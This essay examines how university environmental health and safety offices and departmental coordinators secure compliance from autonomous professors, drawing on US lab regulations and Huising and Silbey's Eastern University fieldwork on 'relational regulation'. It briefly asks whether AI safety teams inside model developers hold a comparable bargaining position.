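# How university safety offices win compliance from autonomous scientists, and whether AI safety teams are in the same position

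## What university safety offices do and whom they answer to

A university's environmental health and safety (EHS) office, or safety office for short, keeps research laboratories within the law on chemicals, biological agents, radiation and hazardous waste. Its staff train researchers, inspect laboratories, arrange waste collection and advise on dangerous procedures. Each laboratory is run by a principal investigator (PI), usually a professor, who decides what research to do and is responsible for what happens there.

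The safety office has no line authority over the PI. Line authority is a superior's power to direct a subordinate's work and discipline the subordinate for refusing. The office often does have formal authority, which is a right under law or university policy to issue instructions about a hazard, whether or not anyone obeys. Companies that build the most capable AI models also employ safety teams, who assess or reduce the models' risks while other people decide on training and release. Is their bargaining position stronger than a university safety office's, weaker, or the same?

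### The people

Most people working in a laboratory are students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians. A large safety office has several kinds of specialist to advise them: health physicists for radiation, industrial hygienists for chemical exposure, biosafety officers for microbes and toxins, environmental managers for waste, and general safety staff. Some universities also employ coordinators, generalists who work within an academic department and keep its laboratories compliant from day to day. Committees made up largely of professors review the riskier work. Department chairs, deans, vice presidents and the president rank above the principal investigator (PI) on the organisation chart.

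The specialists' work is more varied than their titles suggest. David Gillum, a biosafety officer for 28 years, described his in *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* (2023), an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. At the University of New Hampshire, he changed the batteries in the locks of a high-containment laboratory because the IT staff did not want to go through the background checks. When an ice storm cut the power for a week, he called grocery stores looking for dry ice to keep the anthrax and plague samples frozen. The formal role is much narrower. Gillum quotes a 1979 federal monograph that defines the officer's principal function as advising the PI, the laboratory worker and the university's biosafety committee. Some officers can also, in theory, close a laboratory.

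### The rules and whom they hold responsible

Four bodies of US law and policy create most of this work, and each puts the responsibility in a slightly different place.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, has had a standard for chemical laboratories since 1990. *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* requires the employer, here the university, to keep exposures below legal limits and to write and carry out a chemical hygiene plan, which sets out procedures, protective equipment and work practices for that workplace. A chemical hygiene officer provides "technical guidance" on the plan, and the standard lets the employer place that officer anywhere in the organisation.

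The federal standard describes the PI's role only in an appendix, last revised in OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories* (2013). The appendix gives the PI "overall responsibility for chemical hygiene in the laboratory". The hygiene officer inspects and sends reports to the administration, and the department chair then meets the laboratory supervisors to make sure they act on the violations. This advice is non-mandatory, and under the standard a university owes every duty itself whether or not it follows the advice.

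Waste law works in a similar way. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal statute on hazardous waste. Since 2008, universities have been able to opt into a version for academic laboratories, set out in eCFR's *Alternative Requirements for Hazardous Waste Determination and Accumulation of Unwanted Material* (2008). A university that opts in must train everyone who works in its laboratories, label the containers and remove unwanted material at least every twelve months, or within ten days once a laboratory has accumulated more than 55 gallons. A "trained professional", either an employee or an outside contractor, decides what counts as hazardous waste, so the chemist who produced it does not have to. The rule lists PIs among "laboratory workers", alongside interns and technicians. It also covers unpaid researchers, whereas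 the OSHA standard protects only the laboratory's employees.

Safety staff and committees have the most control over work with radiation. A large university can apply for a broad-scope licence, which lets it manage many uses of radioactive material under its own controls. For the broadest kind, eCFR's *Requirements for the issuance of a Type A specific license* calls for a radiation safety committee that includes a radiation safety officer, a representative of management and trained users of the material. Under the licence conditions that FindLaw reproduces, only people the committee has approved, or people working under their direct supervision, may use the material. For the next type of licence down, the safety officer alone approves users. A professor without approval can lawfully do the experiment only under the supervision of someone who has it.

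Biosafety rules come mostly from a funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It makes compliance with its Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules, which cover genetic engineering, a condition of its grants. Under the April 2024 text, the institution must ensure that all such research conforms, and an Institutional Biosafety Committee reviews projects on its behalf. The PI, also "on behalf of the institution", is responsible for full compliance in the conduct of the research. A biosafety officer inspects, advises and reports problems to the committee and the institution. A university has to appoint one only if it does certain kinds of work, such as research at the two highest containment levels or with cultures larger than ten litres.

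These biosafety duties may soon change. In August 2026 the agency published a draft policy, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), that would replace the Guidelines and cover biohazards in general, including unmodified (wild-type) pathogens. It would take effect six months after the final version is published. According to the agency's comparison, NIH (2026), an authorised representative of each university would have to sign an assurance of compliance, valid for four years and subject to the agency's approval. Universities would also have to post their incident reports on a public website. Committees could let one or a few members review some lower-risk experiments. The signature would link university leaders more visibly to the work in their laboratories, though scientists would still carry it out.

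Of the five federal biosafety regimes that Gillum counted in 2023, only the rules on bloodborne pathogens and on "select agents" (a list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins) carried penalties and procedures for establishing criminal guilt. The other three were funding policies, and a university that broke them did not always lose its funding. According to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the government has since replaced its policy on dual-use research, which is research that could serve both benevolent and malicious purposes.

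In all four fields, then, the government relies first on the university to ensure compliance. The university must get its professors to act as it has promised they will, and the safety office makes most of those requests.

### Eastern University and the 1999 inspection

Much of the close research on how scientists respond to safety offices' requests comes from "Eastern University", a pseudonym for a private research university in the eastern United States. It has more than 500 laboratories. Huising and Silbey, in *Governing the gap* (2011), describe how the university managed hazards from the Second World War until 2001. Each group of specialists looked after its own field, followed its own professional standards and wrote an annual report. Nothing disrupted this arrangement in those fifty years.

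In 1999 the EPA inspected Eastern as part of a wider look at higher education. The university had no history of spills, toxic emissions or radioactive leaks. Over five days, inspectors recorded more than 3,000 violations of federal hazardous waste, air and water laws. Both the EPA and the university regarded all but one as minor.

The serious complaint was about organisation. Some laboratories were models of good practice, but others had no accidents and could not show what they did to prevent them. The inspectors could not trace a line of command from a laboratory through the specialist groups to the university's leadership, so they could not tell who was responsible for what. Nobody had been hurt and nothing had leaked, but a regulator who doesn't know who prevents accidents cannot tell whether a good record is due to skill or luck.

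Facing a fine and public embarrassment, Eastern negotiated a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, without admitting it had broken any law. The EPA normally gives an organisation six to twelve months to comply. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, report that Eastern got five years because it had agreed to invent a management system for research laboratories and publish it for other universities to use. A management system is the set of roles, manuals, training, inspections and records through which an organisation regulates itself. The decree covered only environmental law, but the administrators chose to build a system for health and safety as well.

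The new system moved responsibility for compliance from the specialists to the scientists. The chain of responsibility ran from the PI to the department head, then to the deans and vice presidents, and finally to the university's senior administrators. The safety office, with more than fifty staff, was outside this chain and provided help. The university's lead attorney warned the committee designing the system not to confuse this "support network" with the PIs, who in her view had the real responsibility.

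Eastern created coordinators to help the departments. Each department had its own, except that some small departments shared one. The coordinators had worked in laboratories and knew something about safety, but they lacked the specialists' training. The biology department, for example, hired a technician from a local research hospital. Coordinators reported to department chairs, and Huising and Silbey found that the chairs paid little attention unless there was an accident or a persistent violation. Most of the specialists saw the coordinators as interlopers and ignored them as far as they could. One said that when a university-wide initiative came along, staff had learned to "ignore it until it goes away." The coordinators had to work out for themselves how to keep laboratories close to the rules, and they relied largely on their relationships with people around the university.

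Eastern passed its final audit. Before it, the safety staff held a practice audit and picked people they expected to do badly, partly to see how badly they would do and partly, according to Huising and Silbey, to make the same people less likely to be in the official sample. The auditors found full compliance in the form of a well-designed system, but also found that many professors and some administrators did not know the system well. This kind of audit is good evidence that the roles and procedures exist, but much weaker evidence of what people do in the lab.

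### A laboratory's year

Suppose a PI at Eastern runs a biology laboratory that modifies bacteria, uses flammable solvents and keeps a small stock of a radioisotope. Someone from the safety office comes to the PI's office to register the laboratory in a database. The PI signs a statement confirming having read the list of a PI's responsibilities and that the entries for the laboratory's location, hazards and personnel are correct. Everyone in the laboratory, including the PI, then takes safety courses. The courses depend on the hazards, and staff can teach some of them in the laboratory.

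Before starting a new genetic experiment, the PI makes an initial judgement of the containment it needs (the physical barriers and working practices that keep organisms in) and sends the protocol to the biosafety committee. The NIH Guidelines require the committee to have at least five members, including two with no other tie to the university, and bar members from reviewing projects they take part in. The committee assesses the containment, the facilities and the training of the people involved. Many experiments cannot start until the committee approves them, but for some low-risk ones the PI only has to file the paperwork when work begins. Universities have had to post the minutes of these meetings online since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page.

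The committee knows only what the PI chooses to write down and what its members think to ask about. Gillum recalls a researcher who left part of a plague project off the registration forms and disclosed it only when questioned.

Once the work is under way, the laboratory's safety representative, who is a student, postdoctoral researcher or technician, checks the laboratory every week. Eastern deliberately kept the results out of its database. Twice a year, a team that includes specialists from the central office and the department's coordinator carries out a more formal inspection. Some departments add professors and students to the team, while others leave the inspection to the safety staff.

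The inspection report goes to the PI. According to Huising and Silbey, many of the recurring problems are physical: a broken sash on a fume hood (the ventilated cabinet for work with dangerous vapours), an eyewash that does not run, a missing sign, a badly tagged waste bottle, or too many people for the benches. The PI is supposed to have these fixed, and a follow-up inspection checks that they have been. A new first-aid kit only has to be ordered, but repairs to the hood and the eyewash have to wait for the university's facilities office, which was notoriously behind with its work. A professor can therefore be formally responsible for a fault that only another department can repair.

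The PI has 30 days to report a significant accident or violation involving the modified organisms to the biosafety committee and to NIH. Some exposures must be reported immediately, including any possible exposure from a spill at the two highest containment levels.

### Six years of fieldwork at one university

Huising, Silbey and a team of ethnographers watched Eastern build this system from 2001 through 2007, with support from the National Science Foundation. Each researcher followed a different group, such as the scientists, administrators, specialists or software designers. Some sat in on the meetings where a committee designed the system, while others worked in laboratories and waited for the committee's decisions to reach them. The team also conducted interviews, collected documents, ran several surveys and met every week to compare notes. For the 2011 paper, Huising and Silbey picked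 out more than 30 practical compliance questions, such as what may go down a laboratory drain, and traced how the people involved settled each one. The 2013 paper draws mainly on notes from the committee that argued over what should happen to people who broke the rules.

Work like this is good at showing how things happen. A researcher in the room can see a specialist avoid a coordinator, or a committee spend months defining a minor incident, events that an inspection database would not record. Such work cannot show how common this behaviour is at other universities, and it cannot easily show that the new system made anyone safer. Eastern had no spills or leaks on record before the inspection, so a clean environmental record afterwards would prove very little.

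Eastern was also unusual. Huising and Silbey chose it as a "true believer", a term from earlier research for organisations that pursue environmental goals partly on principle, and its administrators committed a lot of time and money. Its difficulties are therefore more informative than its successes. If a rich university that wanted to comply still struggled to get its professors' attention, money and good intentions are probably not enough anywhere. But a method that worked there, with fifty specialists and a willing administration, may not work at a university that has neither.

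## Why a safety office cannot simply give orders

Eastern's safety office had more than fifty specialists and the backing of a court-enforceable settlement, but professors could still ignore it. Suppose a health physicist finds radioisotopes in an unlocked freezer in a biology laboratory. She has no line authority, so she cannot tell the professor to drop the project or hand it to someone else. She does have formal authority over radioactive material, so she can tell the laboratory to lock the freezer, but people there may still leave it unlocked after she goes home.

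In *To Hive or to Hold?*, a study of radiation and biosafety specialists at Eastern, Huising (2015) builds on this difference between a right to command and the capacity to get people to obey, which she takes from two sociologists. Dennis Wrong used the term "manifest authority" for the capacity to order or forbid specific actions successfully. Eliot Freidson (1968) wrote that institutions may lead a horse to water, and asked how anyone could make it drink. A university can grant formal authority once, in a policy or a licence, but manifest authority depends on the researcher accepting each instruction as legitimate and acting on it.

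Eastern's specialists had a good deal of formal authority. A laboratory needed an internal licence to work with radioisotopes or biological materials, and the chief health physicist and the chief biosafety officer chaired the committees that approved the work. The licence set detailed rules on containment, storage and disposal. But while a committee can delay an experiment until the paperwork is right, it can't constantly watch the researchers in the years that follow. Researchers kept snacks in drawers and water bottles behind books, even though the rules banned food in laboratories.

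Line authority would not guarantee obedience either. According to a question-and-answer article from the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, the hierarchy that reliably commands compliance has always been "more an aspiration than an empirical description". Still, a factory manager can discipline a worker who ignores an order, while a safety officer has to ask somebody else to do it.

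### Clients who did not ask for advice

Huising treats researchers as the safety specialists' clients and compares them with the clients of doctors and lawyers. A patient goes to a doctor because something is wrong and expects the advice to help. If they fall out, the patient can find another doctor and the doctor can stop seeing the patient. Patients who ignore advice mostly harm themselves, and they may even increase the doctor's income, since they often come back needing more expensive treatment.

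The university assigns safety staff their laboratories, and neither side can dismiss the other. Their advice may solve a problem for the university or the state while taking up the researcher's time. Safety staff also depend on researchers more than a doctor depends on patients, because a biosafety officer whose laboratories don't follow the rules has achieved little. Managers can step in when researchers complain, and at Eastern the biosafety officers eventually lost part of their work because of such complaints.

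Safety advice often protects a student at the bench, while the PI, who may rarely be in the laboratory, mainly notices the hours lost to following it.

Government inspectors also deal with unwilling clients, but they have the power of the state behind them. Regulatory models that have emerged since the 1980s leave the regulated organisation itself to set standards, design programmes and enforce the rules, according to *Accountability infrastructures* (Huising and Silbey, 2021). At a university, much of the daily enforcement then falls to staff with lower status than the people they are supposed to regulate.

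### What protects a professor

Huising and Silbey begin their 2013 paper with a joke from George Shultz, the former US secretary of state, who also taught at Stanford. In business, he told students, you have to be careful when you tell people to do something, because they will probably do it. In government, you don't have to worry about that. In a university, "you aren't supposed to tell anyone to do anything in the first place."

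The most obvious reason is tenure, which protects a professor's job. Senior professors also help govern the university. Even closing a laboratory may hurt the wrong people. In *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance*, safety staff and researchers in a journal club of the American Chemical Society's Division of Chemical Health and Safety (DCHAS) annotated the 2013 paper. One participant wrote that a tenured professor still gets paid while the laboratory is shut, and the graduate students suffer instead. Tenure can also keep junior professors quiet. Another participant asked how far new professors would speak up when older colleagues would help decide their tenure in five years.

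Status matters even when nobody's job is at stake. Huising describes a radiation specialist named Mike who visited a laboratory to announce new rules on waste disposal. The professor who ran the laboratory introduced him with the words "This is Mike, and he is here to tell you about some bullshit." Mike could still announce the rules, but the professor had already signaled to everyone that they weren't worth taking seriously.

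The most celebrated professors get the most protection. *Governing Inside the Organization* (Gray and Silbey, 2014) draws on interviews at 55 universities and six years of fieldwork at one. Many scientists' laboratories had failed inspections, and if the scientist was a "star", university staff often fixed the problems themselves rather than insist that the professor do it. The laboratory then complies, but the professor learns that someone else will fix the problem. These examples show how status can protect a scientist, but inspection records would be needed to measure how large the effect is.

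Grant money also strengthens the professor's position. Research grants pay for students and equipment, and universities usually take a share for overheads. A professor with large grants can often move to another university and take much of the research along. According to one participant in the DCHAS discussion, many professors don't identify strongly with their university and think they need to change employers to get better resources. A dean who confronts a well-funded professor at a safety officer's request therefore puts some of the university's income at risk.

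Breaking a funder's safety rules can put the same grant money at risk, so the university can threaten professors with its loss. The threat works only if they believe the funder will act.

### Work that outsiders cannot judge

The scientists in Gray and Silbey's study said that their work was different from factory work, where an inspector can watch the same operation many times and learn what it looks like when it goes right. Laboratories carry out many procedures only once, usually with small quantities, and the hazards of some materials are unknown because nobody has made them before. "They're new substances we've created as part of our research," one chemist said, and concluded that the laws being applied to chemists were not really relevant. On this view, only another research scientist could know what was dangerous.

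This is partly true, since nobody can write a complete hazard sheet for a compound that did not exist last week. But an unlabelled waste bottle or a missing lab coat is an old problem, and a safety specialist may know more about it than the chemist does. Huising and Silbey found that Eastern's scientists knew the properties of their materials that mattered for research, but paid less attention to the health and environmental effects of using, storing and disposing of them. Gray and Silbey add that scientists who dismissed regulators as incompetent often had little or no face-to-face contact with them. Gray and Silbey also reject the scientists' view that factory safety is simple routine.

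When inspectors cannot judge an experiment, they tend to check what they can see, such as labels, signs and records. One participant in the DCHAS discussion recalled inspectors from graduate school who concentrated on minor checklist items and overlooked serious problems that were not on the list. A visit like that gives researchers another reason to think the safety office doesn't understand their work.

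### Loose coupling between policy and practice

A university can adopt a new waste policy, and a laboratory can carry on as before until something spills or an inspector arrives. Organisation theorists call this loose coupling, a term that owes much to Karl Weick's *Educational organizations as loosely coupled systems* (1976). Weick argued, against the usual view, that the parts of an organisation are often loosely connected, so a change in one may have little effect on another.

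Universities have good reasons to work this way. Huising and Silbey mention that departments can adapt to local conditions, a failure in one need not damage the others, and scientists have more control over their own work. Chemists and neuroscientists would probably do worse research under a single detailed rulebook. But a safety office cannot change a policy at the centre and expect 500 laboratories to change with it. Eastern's final audit found this problem even in a well-designed system.

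The rules leave laboratories a lot to work out. Federal waste rules, for example, require caps on jars of hazardous waste. A scientist in Gray and Silbey's study wanted to know how tight the cap had to be, since acids in a tightly capped bottle could explode. Another question was whether inspectors would cite a laboratory that had caps on 72 of its 75 jars. Such questions are partly complaints, but someone has to answer them. Professors and senior scientists generally left it to their students and staff to meet these requirements.

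### Two hierarchies

Universities combine two kinds of organisation. On the academic side, professors make many decisions collectively, and the department heads and deans above them are usually professors too. On the administrative side, offices such as safety and facilities work like ordinary bureaucracies, with managers and subordinates. Henry Mintzberg's *Structure in 5's* (1980) lists the "professional bureaucracy", an organisation built around skilled experts, as one of five basic forms.

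A university's academic and administrative sides meet only near the top, so an inspector and a professor usually share no boss who deals with either of them day to day. At Eastern, legal responsibility for compliance ran up the academic side, but responsibility for the safety office's own failures did not. The lead attorney told the committee designing the system that she was responsible if the office did not do its job.

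John Butts, a facilities coordinator at one of Eastern's research centres, described to the same committee how staff escalate a complaint. The laboratory's safety representative talks to the person causing the problem and, if that fails, to the PI. If the PI says "don't bother me" instead of complying, the representative brings in the department's coordinator, who tries the PI again. After another "don't bother me", they go to the department head. If the head gets the same answer, the matter goes to the department's safety committee, which Butts called "all powerful". Huising and Silbey thought he was being ironic, since the committee was made up of professors who did not want to be bothered either.

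The department head has more authority on paper than in practice. Participants in the DCHAS discussion pointed out that heads are mostly still colleagues of the professors they oversee. One participant's department head worked across the hall, had seen the state of the participant's laboratory and chose to ignore it. University presidents have more power, but they change more often than professors, and another participant said that professors often wait for a president's interest in safety to pass.

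Gray and Silbey describe a dispute that neither side could settle by giving orders. A professor pried up a cracked floor tile in his office, found asbestos and called the safety office. Something went wrong during the visit, and the professor, who had meetings in the office that afternoon, threw the staff out. The staff decided to seal the room and keep him out for a week. He thought they wanted to punish him and did not understand the university's priorities, while they thought his behaviour showed why they needed to use their full authority. The staff had formal authority over the asbestos, but they needed an administrator with connections across the university to get the floor fixed. The administrator got the facilities department to do the work instead, and its workers sealed the floor on the first day and repaired it within a few hours on the next.

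Some university laboratories do have a single line of command. According to the *CBETA Design Report, Cornell-BNL ERL Test Accelerator* (2017), the director of Cornell's accelerator laboratory appoints its safety director and safety committee, and both act with the laboratory director's authority. Every staff member answers to a supervisor, and every student to an advisor. But an accelerator is a large shared facility with one person in charge, whereas a typical science department is a collection of small laboratories, each run by its own professor.

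### Responsibility without the power to fix things

One serious complaint from professors is that they answer for faults, such as a broken fume hood, that only the facilities office can repair. Huising and Silbey call this a gap between agency (the ability to correct a problem) and accountability (responsibility and legal liability for it). At Eastern, nearly every conversation about failed inspections turned to problems with facilities. Even small corrections can depend on other people. One Eastern laboratory had to wait for the safety office to send waste tags and warning signs.

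The staff seemed to the scientists to be the ones saying "don't bother me". One participant in the DCHAS discussion remembered struggling as a graduate student to find out whom to ask for repairs, who would do them and who would pay, while the research had to wait. Another thought it unfair to hold PIs accountable without also holding the university accountable for providing a safe workplace.

Crowding is harder to blame on professors or universities alone. For about twenty years before the 2013 paper, universities built laboratory space more slowly than research funding grew. Professors won grants and hired more people than they had benches for. They chose to hire, but their universities accepted the grants without providing the space.

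Listing problems that a PI can't fix probably makes the safety office's other instructions less persuasive. If a report includes an eyewash that facilities has failed to repair for months, the PI has a reason to take the rest of the list less seriously, including problems the lab could fix that afternoon, such as a student not wearing a lab coat.

One participant in the DCHAS discussion guessed that about 20% of professors don't care about safety, 20% actively seek the safety office's help, and the remaining 60% go along with whatever their department does. This guess reflects only one person's experience, but if it is roughly right, a safety office has more to gain from making compliance easy and normal for the 60% than from trying to command the professors who refuse.

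## Relational regulation: how coordinators keep laboratories close to the rules

At Eastern, the new departmental coordinators were mainly responsible for making compliance easy and normal. They inspected laboratories, judged what they saw and tried to persuade researchers to fix persistent problems. Their checklist included questions such as "Are chemicals stored appropriately when not in use?", but nobody had defined appropriate storage or decided whether a chemist who put a bottle down for an hour was still using it. "We are literally flying by the seat of our pants," one coordinator complained. The specialists had helped write the checklist but were unwilling to help the coordinators use it.

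Huising and Silbey watched the coordinators work out how to do the job, and in 2011 they named the method relational regulation. Coordinators keep laboratory practice within an acceptable range around the rules by understanding and using the relationships that make up the university. Huising and Silbey describe the result as "close to compliant" because they think no general rule can fit every situation in every laboratory, so someone has to keep managing the gap between rule and practice.

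### What the term leaves out

Huising and Silbey take the word "relational" from the sociologist Mustafa Emirbayer, who argued that social life consists more of continuing dealings between people than of fixed units. A coordinator who thinks this way asks who repairs the pipes, who taught a student to pour acid down a sink, and who would have to agree before the student could stop. Other scholars have used the word for work that helps colleagues grow emotionally, or for teams with mutual respect, good communication and shared goals. Relational regulation in Huising and Silbey's sense requires none of these, and it can work even if the professor dislikes the coordinator throughout.

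Relational regulation also takes more than interpreting a rule. Every rule needs some interpretation before anyone can follow it, and an inspector can decide alone at her desk what "appropriate storage" means. To practise relational regulation, she would also have to find out how storage in that laboratory depends on other people, and then use those connections to change it. Huising and Silbey see something similar in Heimer and Staffen's study of neonatal intensive care. Parents there gradually realised that they could not be responsible parents on their own and had to work with hospital staff, in a place where other people were in charge.

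### How clear is a clear corridor?

One of the coordinators' early problems was obstructed corridors. City rules required exits and main corridors to be clear, but left the inspector to decide whether an object would hinder an evacuation or the fire department. Eastern's corridors contained bicycles, desks, copy machines, freezers, centrifuges and shelves of experiments in progress, partly because the laboratories were short of space. A city inspector had recently "dumped" a building, which meant sending everyone out until he thought the corridors were clear enough. Many laboratories run day and night, and an unplanned interruption can destroy an experiment, so the scientists begged the coordinators to find out what inspectors would allow.

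A coordinator asked the safety specialist how much clearance a corridor needed. "It's a real number," the coordinator said. "People call me and ask for it." The specialist had no number to give, because he judged each corridor by who used it, what they did there, the building and sometimes even the city block. He could only advise floor by floor.

The specialist may well have been right, but the coordinator could not take "it depends" back to an anxious professor, and he lacked the experience to make the judgement himself. A department administrator said that coordinators lost face every time they couldn't answer a question. Because they had little technical standing, they badly needed answers they could give quickly and explain.

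### What may go down the drain

Huising and Silbey drew four practices from their notes on how the coordinators found such answers, and they acknowledge that other workplaces may produce different ones. Their main example is a researcher asking a coordinator which liquids a laboratory can pour down the sink and which it must bottle for the hazardous waste contractor.

In the first practice, "narrating the gap", coordinators tell one another where the rules and daily work diverge. A few months after the coordinators started, a senior administrator set up a weekly meeting for them. He expected scientists to resist the new system and thought the coordinators would like a confidential place to complain about PIs. Half an hour into the first meeting, they were comparing problems instead, and they kept this up every week for several years. A coordinator who heard colleagues describe the same confusion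 in their own departments could tell that the problem wasn't limited to one careless laboratory.

The group had received contradictory advice about drains. Joe, a biohazard specialist, had told them to sterilise everything to do with animals with bleach. He had also said that the blood of certain species could go down the drain but bleach could not, so there seemed to be no way to pour away blood bleached as instructed. Another coordinator warned the group that Joe knew biosafety but tended to forget the rules on sewers and waste.

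The coordinators then asked anyone who might know, whatever their job, including scientists, facilities workers, safety staff at other universities and their own families. Huising and Silbey call this "inquiring without constraint". One coordinator's spouse said that a 10% bleach solution was strong enough to decontaminate blood, but laboratories were soaking blood for anywhere from one to thirty minutes. A spouse and a web search are weak sources for a safety rule, and the coordinators went back to several specialists before they settled on a soaking time of twenty minutes.

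The coordinators still did not know whether bleach could go down the drain. A university training course had taught them that even coffee was technically too acidic, so bleach seemed unlikely to be acceptable. One said that a liquid was fine if its pH was between 5 and 10. Another asked for the pH of a 10% bleach solution, and a third admitted never having thought about it and offered to find out.

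### Alchemy in the basement

The inquiry widened when a coordinator noticed small sinks inside many of the fume hoods where people did biological work. Scientists were pouring chemical waste down the sinks, and they said the drains led to a system that purified it before it reached the sewer. The coordinators had never heard of this system, and one joked that the scientists believed in a machine performing "alchemy in the basement". The specialists were reluctant to discuss plumbing, which they said was outside their expertise. One coordinator found out where the waste went through someone he had got to know in the facilities department.

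The coordinators now had conflicting stories and had to work out which were true and where. Huising and Silbey call this "integrating pluralistic accounts". The coordinators used blueprints and what scientists, facilities managers and specialists told them to piece together a history that no single person had been able to give them.

One old building once had its own treatment facility, so the specialists let its laboratories pour more down the drain than others could. They didn't explain why. When scientists moved to other buildings, they kept the habit and passed it on.

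The belief about tanks was also partly true. Several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid, and the university had connected the drains of older buildings to them. Over the next forty years, renovations cut some of the connections and removed some of the tanks. Builders also put five-gallon tanks under the sinks in some laboratories on some floors. Older scientists who remembered the original systems taught younger ones to pour waste down the drain as they did. Biological material might interfere with the surviving tanks, and it was unclear whether anyone had checked the legal status of the 45-year-old ones.

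Given this history, someone who poured acid down an untreated drain may have been following advice that was correct in another building. Reprimanding that person would not have corrected the same belief in others.

### The sticker and the specialists' objections

The last of the four practices is "crafting pragmatic accommodations", which means settling on something that people can do and that comes close enough to the rule. The coordinators separated what the law required from what the specialists preferred. They concluded that the plumbing was too complicated to rely on and asked for one standard message for the whole university. The resulting 8-by-11-inch sticker above the laboratory sinks lists 11 categories of substance that may go down the drain. Everything else goes into a bottle for the waste contractor. The coordinators planned to adjust the rule with the scientists where local conditions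 justified it, for example where a fume hood had a purifying drain.

The specialists argued hard against the sticker. They said no single rule could apply to every laboratory, so any standard document would misstate the regulations somewhere. They also thought it wasteful, because the list was cautious and some laboratories would bottle liquids they could safely and legally have poured away, leaving the contractor more to collect. Lists for individual laboratories could have avoided this.

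The coordinators agreed that no document could capture every laboratory's situation, but said this one was the best solution for the moment. They turned down customised lists because they believed one simple rule would bring more laboratories up to an acceptable standard. Huising and Silbey side with the coordinators and accuse the specialists of obstructing a good solution by insisting on a perfect one.

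For drains, the coordinators had the better argument. Bottling waste unnecessarily costs money, but pouring acid into an untreated drain breaks the law and may pollute. The specialists' tailored advice had also caused part of the problem, because scientists remembered the permission but never learned the reason for it. The coordinators' argument works only where there is a cautious rule that laboratories can follow. Corridors have no obvious rule of this kind, because a ban on keeping anything in them would force laboratories to take back freezers and centrifuges they had no room for.

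In this case, "accommodation" made the rule stricter. The coordinators shortened the list of what scientists could pour away, accepting the extra waste so that people could remember the rule.

### Three conditions

Huising and Silbey argue that this way of working needs outside inspection, slack time and loose supervision.

Outside inspection gives the staff a reason to care about the result and gives others a reason to listen. Eastern's coordinators persuaded rather than commanded, but under the consent decree the EPA would return to certify the university's compliance, and city and state inspectors could also visit. Huising and Silbey think self-regulation fails when it relies entirely on the goodwill of the people it regulates.

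The slack time was partly an accident of a vague job description. The coordinators found only three scheduled duties in it: meeting their department's laboratory safety representatives at least once a year, inspecting the laboratories twice a year and attending a monthly university-wide meeting. They were also supposed to help chair departmental safety committees, but most of these met no more than once a semester. This left time to look through archives, visit laboratories outside their own departments and trace pipes. A manager who expected an inspection report for every hour worked would probably have stopped the plumbing research early.

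Huising and Silbey call the loose supervision of coordinators "macromanagement". Nobody told the coordinators which questions to pursue or whom they could ask. They were careful and deferential with professors, but they argued openly with the leaders of the safety office and were unafraid because their academic departments supported them. Huising and Silbey never saw them go over those leaders' heads to the university's senior administration.

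The authors call these conditions necessary but not sufficient. Coordinators at Eastern worked under broadly the same conditions, but some stayed on the edge of the group and a few never took part. Some of those few left the university within months. New coordinators did not always join either.

It is harder to tell whether all three conditions are necessary, because the one university studied had all of them. It is difficult to see how anyone could have reconstructed the history of the drains without spare time. Loose supervision seems easier to replace, since a good manager could have told the coordinators to ask the facilities department. A much better test would be to compare this university with others that each lacked one condition.

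### How well did it work?

The EPA declared Eastern compliant and lifted the consent decree in its seventh year. The agency accepted that laboratories did not always follow every regulation, but it was convinced that the university now had a way to detect and respond to lapses, which EPA inspectors had found missing in 1999.

This was a success, but the 2011 paper does not compare injuries before and after the coordinators arrived. Huising and Silbey write that the sticker keeps wastewater close to what the rules require, but they report neither measurements of the wastewater nor how many people obeyed the sticker. The coordinators' contribution is also hard to separate from the effects of the university's spending, the specialists' continuing work and the prospect of another EPA visit.

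Senior managers could not see much of the work that Huising and Silbey consider decisive. They noticed the coordinators at the centre of the group, and thought them technically strong, creative, personable and productive. They attributed the coordinators' success to individual talent and missed the weekly exchange of information behind it. An administrator with this view could easily have cancelled the meetings to save time, or hired one talented coordinator and expected the same results.

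More data might not have helped the coordinators. *The illusion of accountability* (Silbey and Agrawal, 2011) draws on two years of observing the creation of a database for managing hazards in university laboratories. People wanted the information but feared that someone would misuse it, and together the desire and the fear kept the database from serving its basic purpose of surveillance.

### Sociological citizens in other workplaces

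Silbey and her colleagues use the term "sociological citizens" for people who, like the coordinators, see their own job as one part of a network of other people's work and use that network to get things done. In *The sociological citizen* (Silbey, 2011), her introduction to a special issue of the journal Regulation & Governance, Silbey discusses the Eastern study alongside research on very different jobs.

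In the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, labour inspectors worked with the federal banking system to build a system for checking wage and severance payments across many firms. Four inspectors could then do work that would otherwise have needed 99. At a Mexican microfinance bank, some loan officers bent the rules for clients whose circumstances they knew well, for example by restructuring their loans. Branches that mixed these officers with others who followed the rules to the letter generally had higher repayment than branches where either type predominated.

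That last result suggests that flexible staff do better with stricter colleagues beside them. The Brazilian inspectors likewise began with heavy-handed enforcement, so that employers could see what would happen if they refused to negotiate later. Silbey concludes that relational regulation works alongside conventional enforcement rather than replacing it. She also thinks colleagues who do the same job differently can restrain each other's excesses. At Eastern, the specialists who opposed the sticker arguably restrained the coordinators in this way.

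Some restraint is necessary because relational regulation can also serve bad ends. Silbey points out that drug dealers and criminal conspirators also build networks and improvise. In a study of counterterrorism at seaports and airports, officials sometimes made practical adjustments that narrowed the goals they were supposed to achieve.

She acknowledges that nobody knows how common sociological citizens are. The researchers noticed the pattern while comparing notes on unconnected projects, and she says that finding the conditions that produce it would take a more systematic sample. Because the collection was built around people who did their jobs unusually well, it also reveals little about people who used the same methods and failed.

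### Later work, and the problem of power

Silbey's *Why do laws need to be practical?* compares a biology department and a chemistry department to examine what safety staff do. The two had similar risks and similar amounts of hazardous waste, and both ended up complying with the law. The chemists came to treat safety as part of doing science, while the biologists treated it as part of the setting in which they did science. Silbey attributes this difference to safety administrators who adapted their approach to each department's culture. The comparison is useful because the hazards were roughly the same, although the departments may have differed in many other ways.

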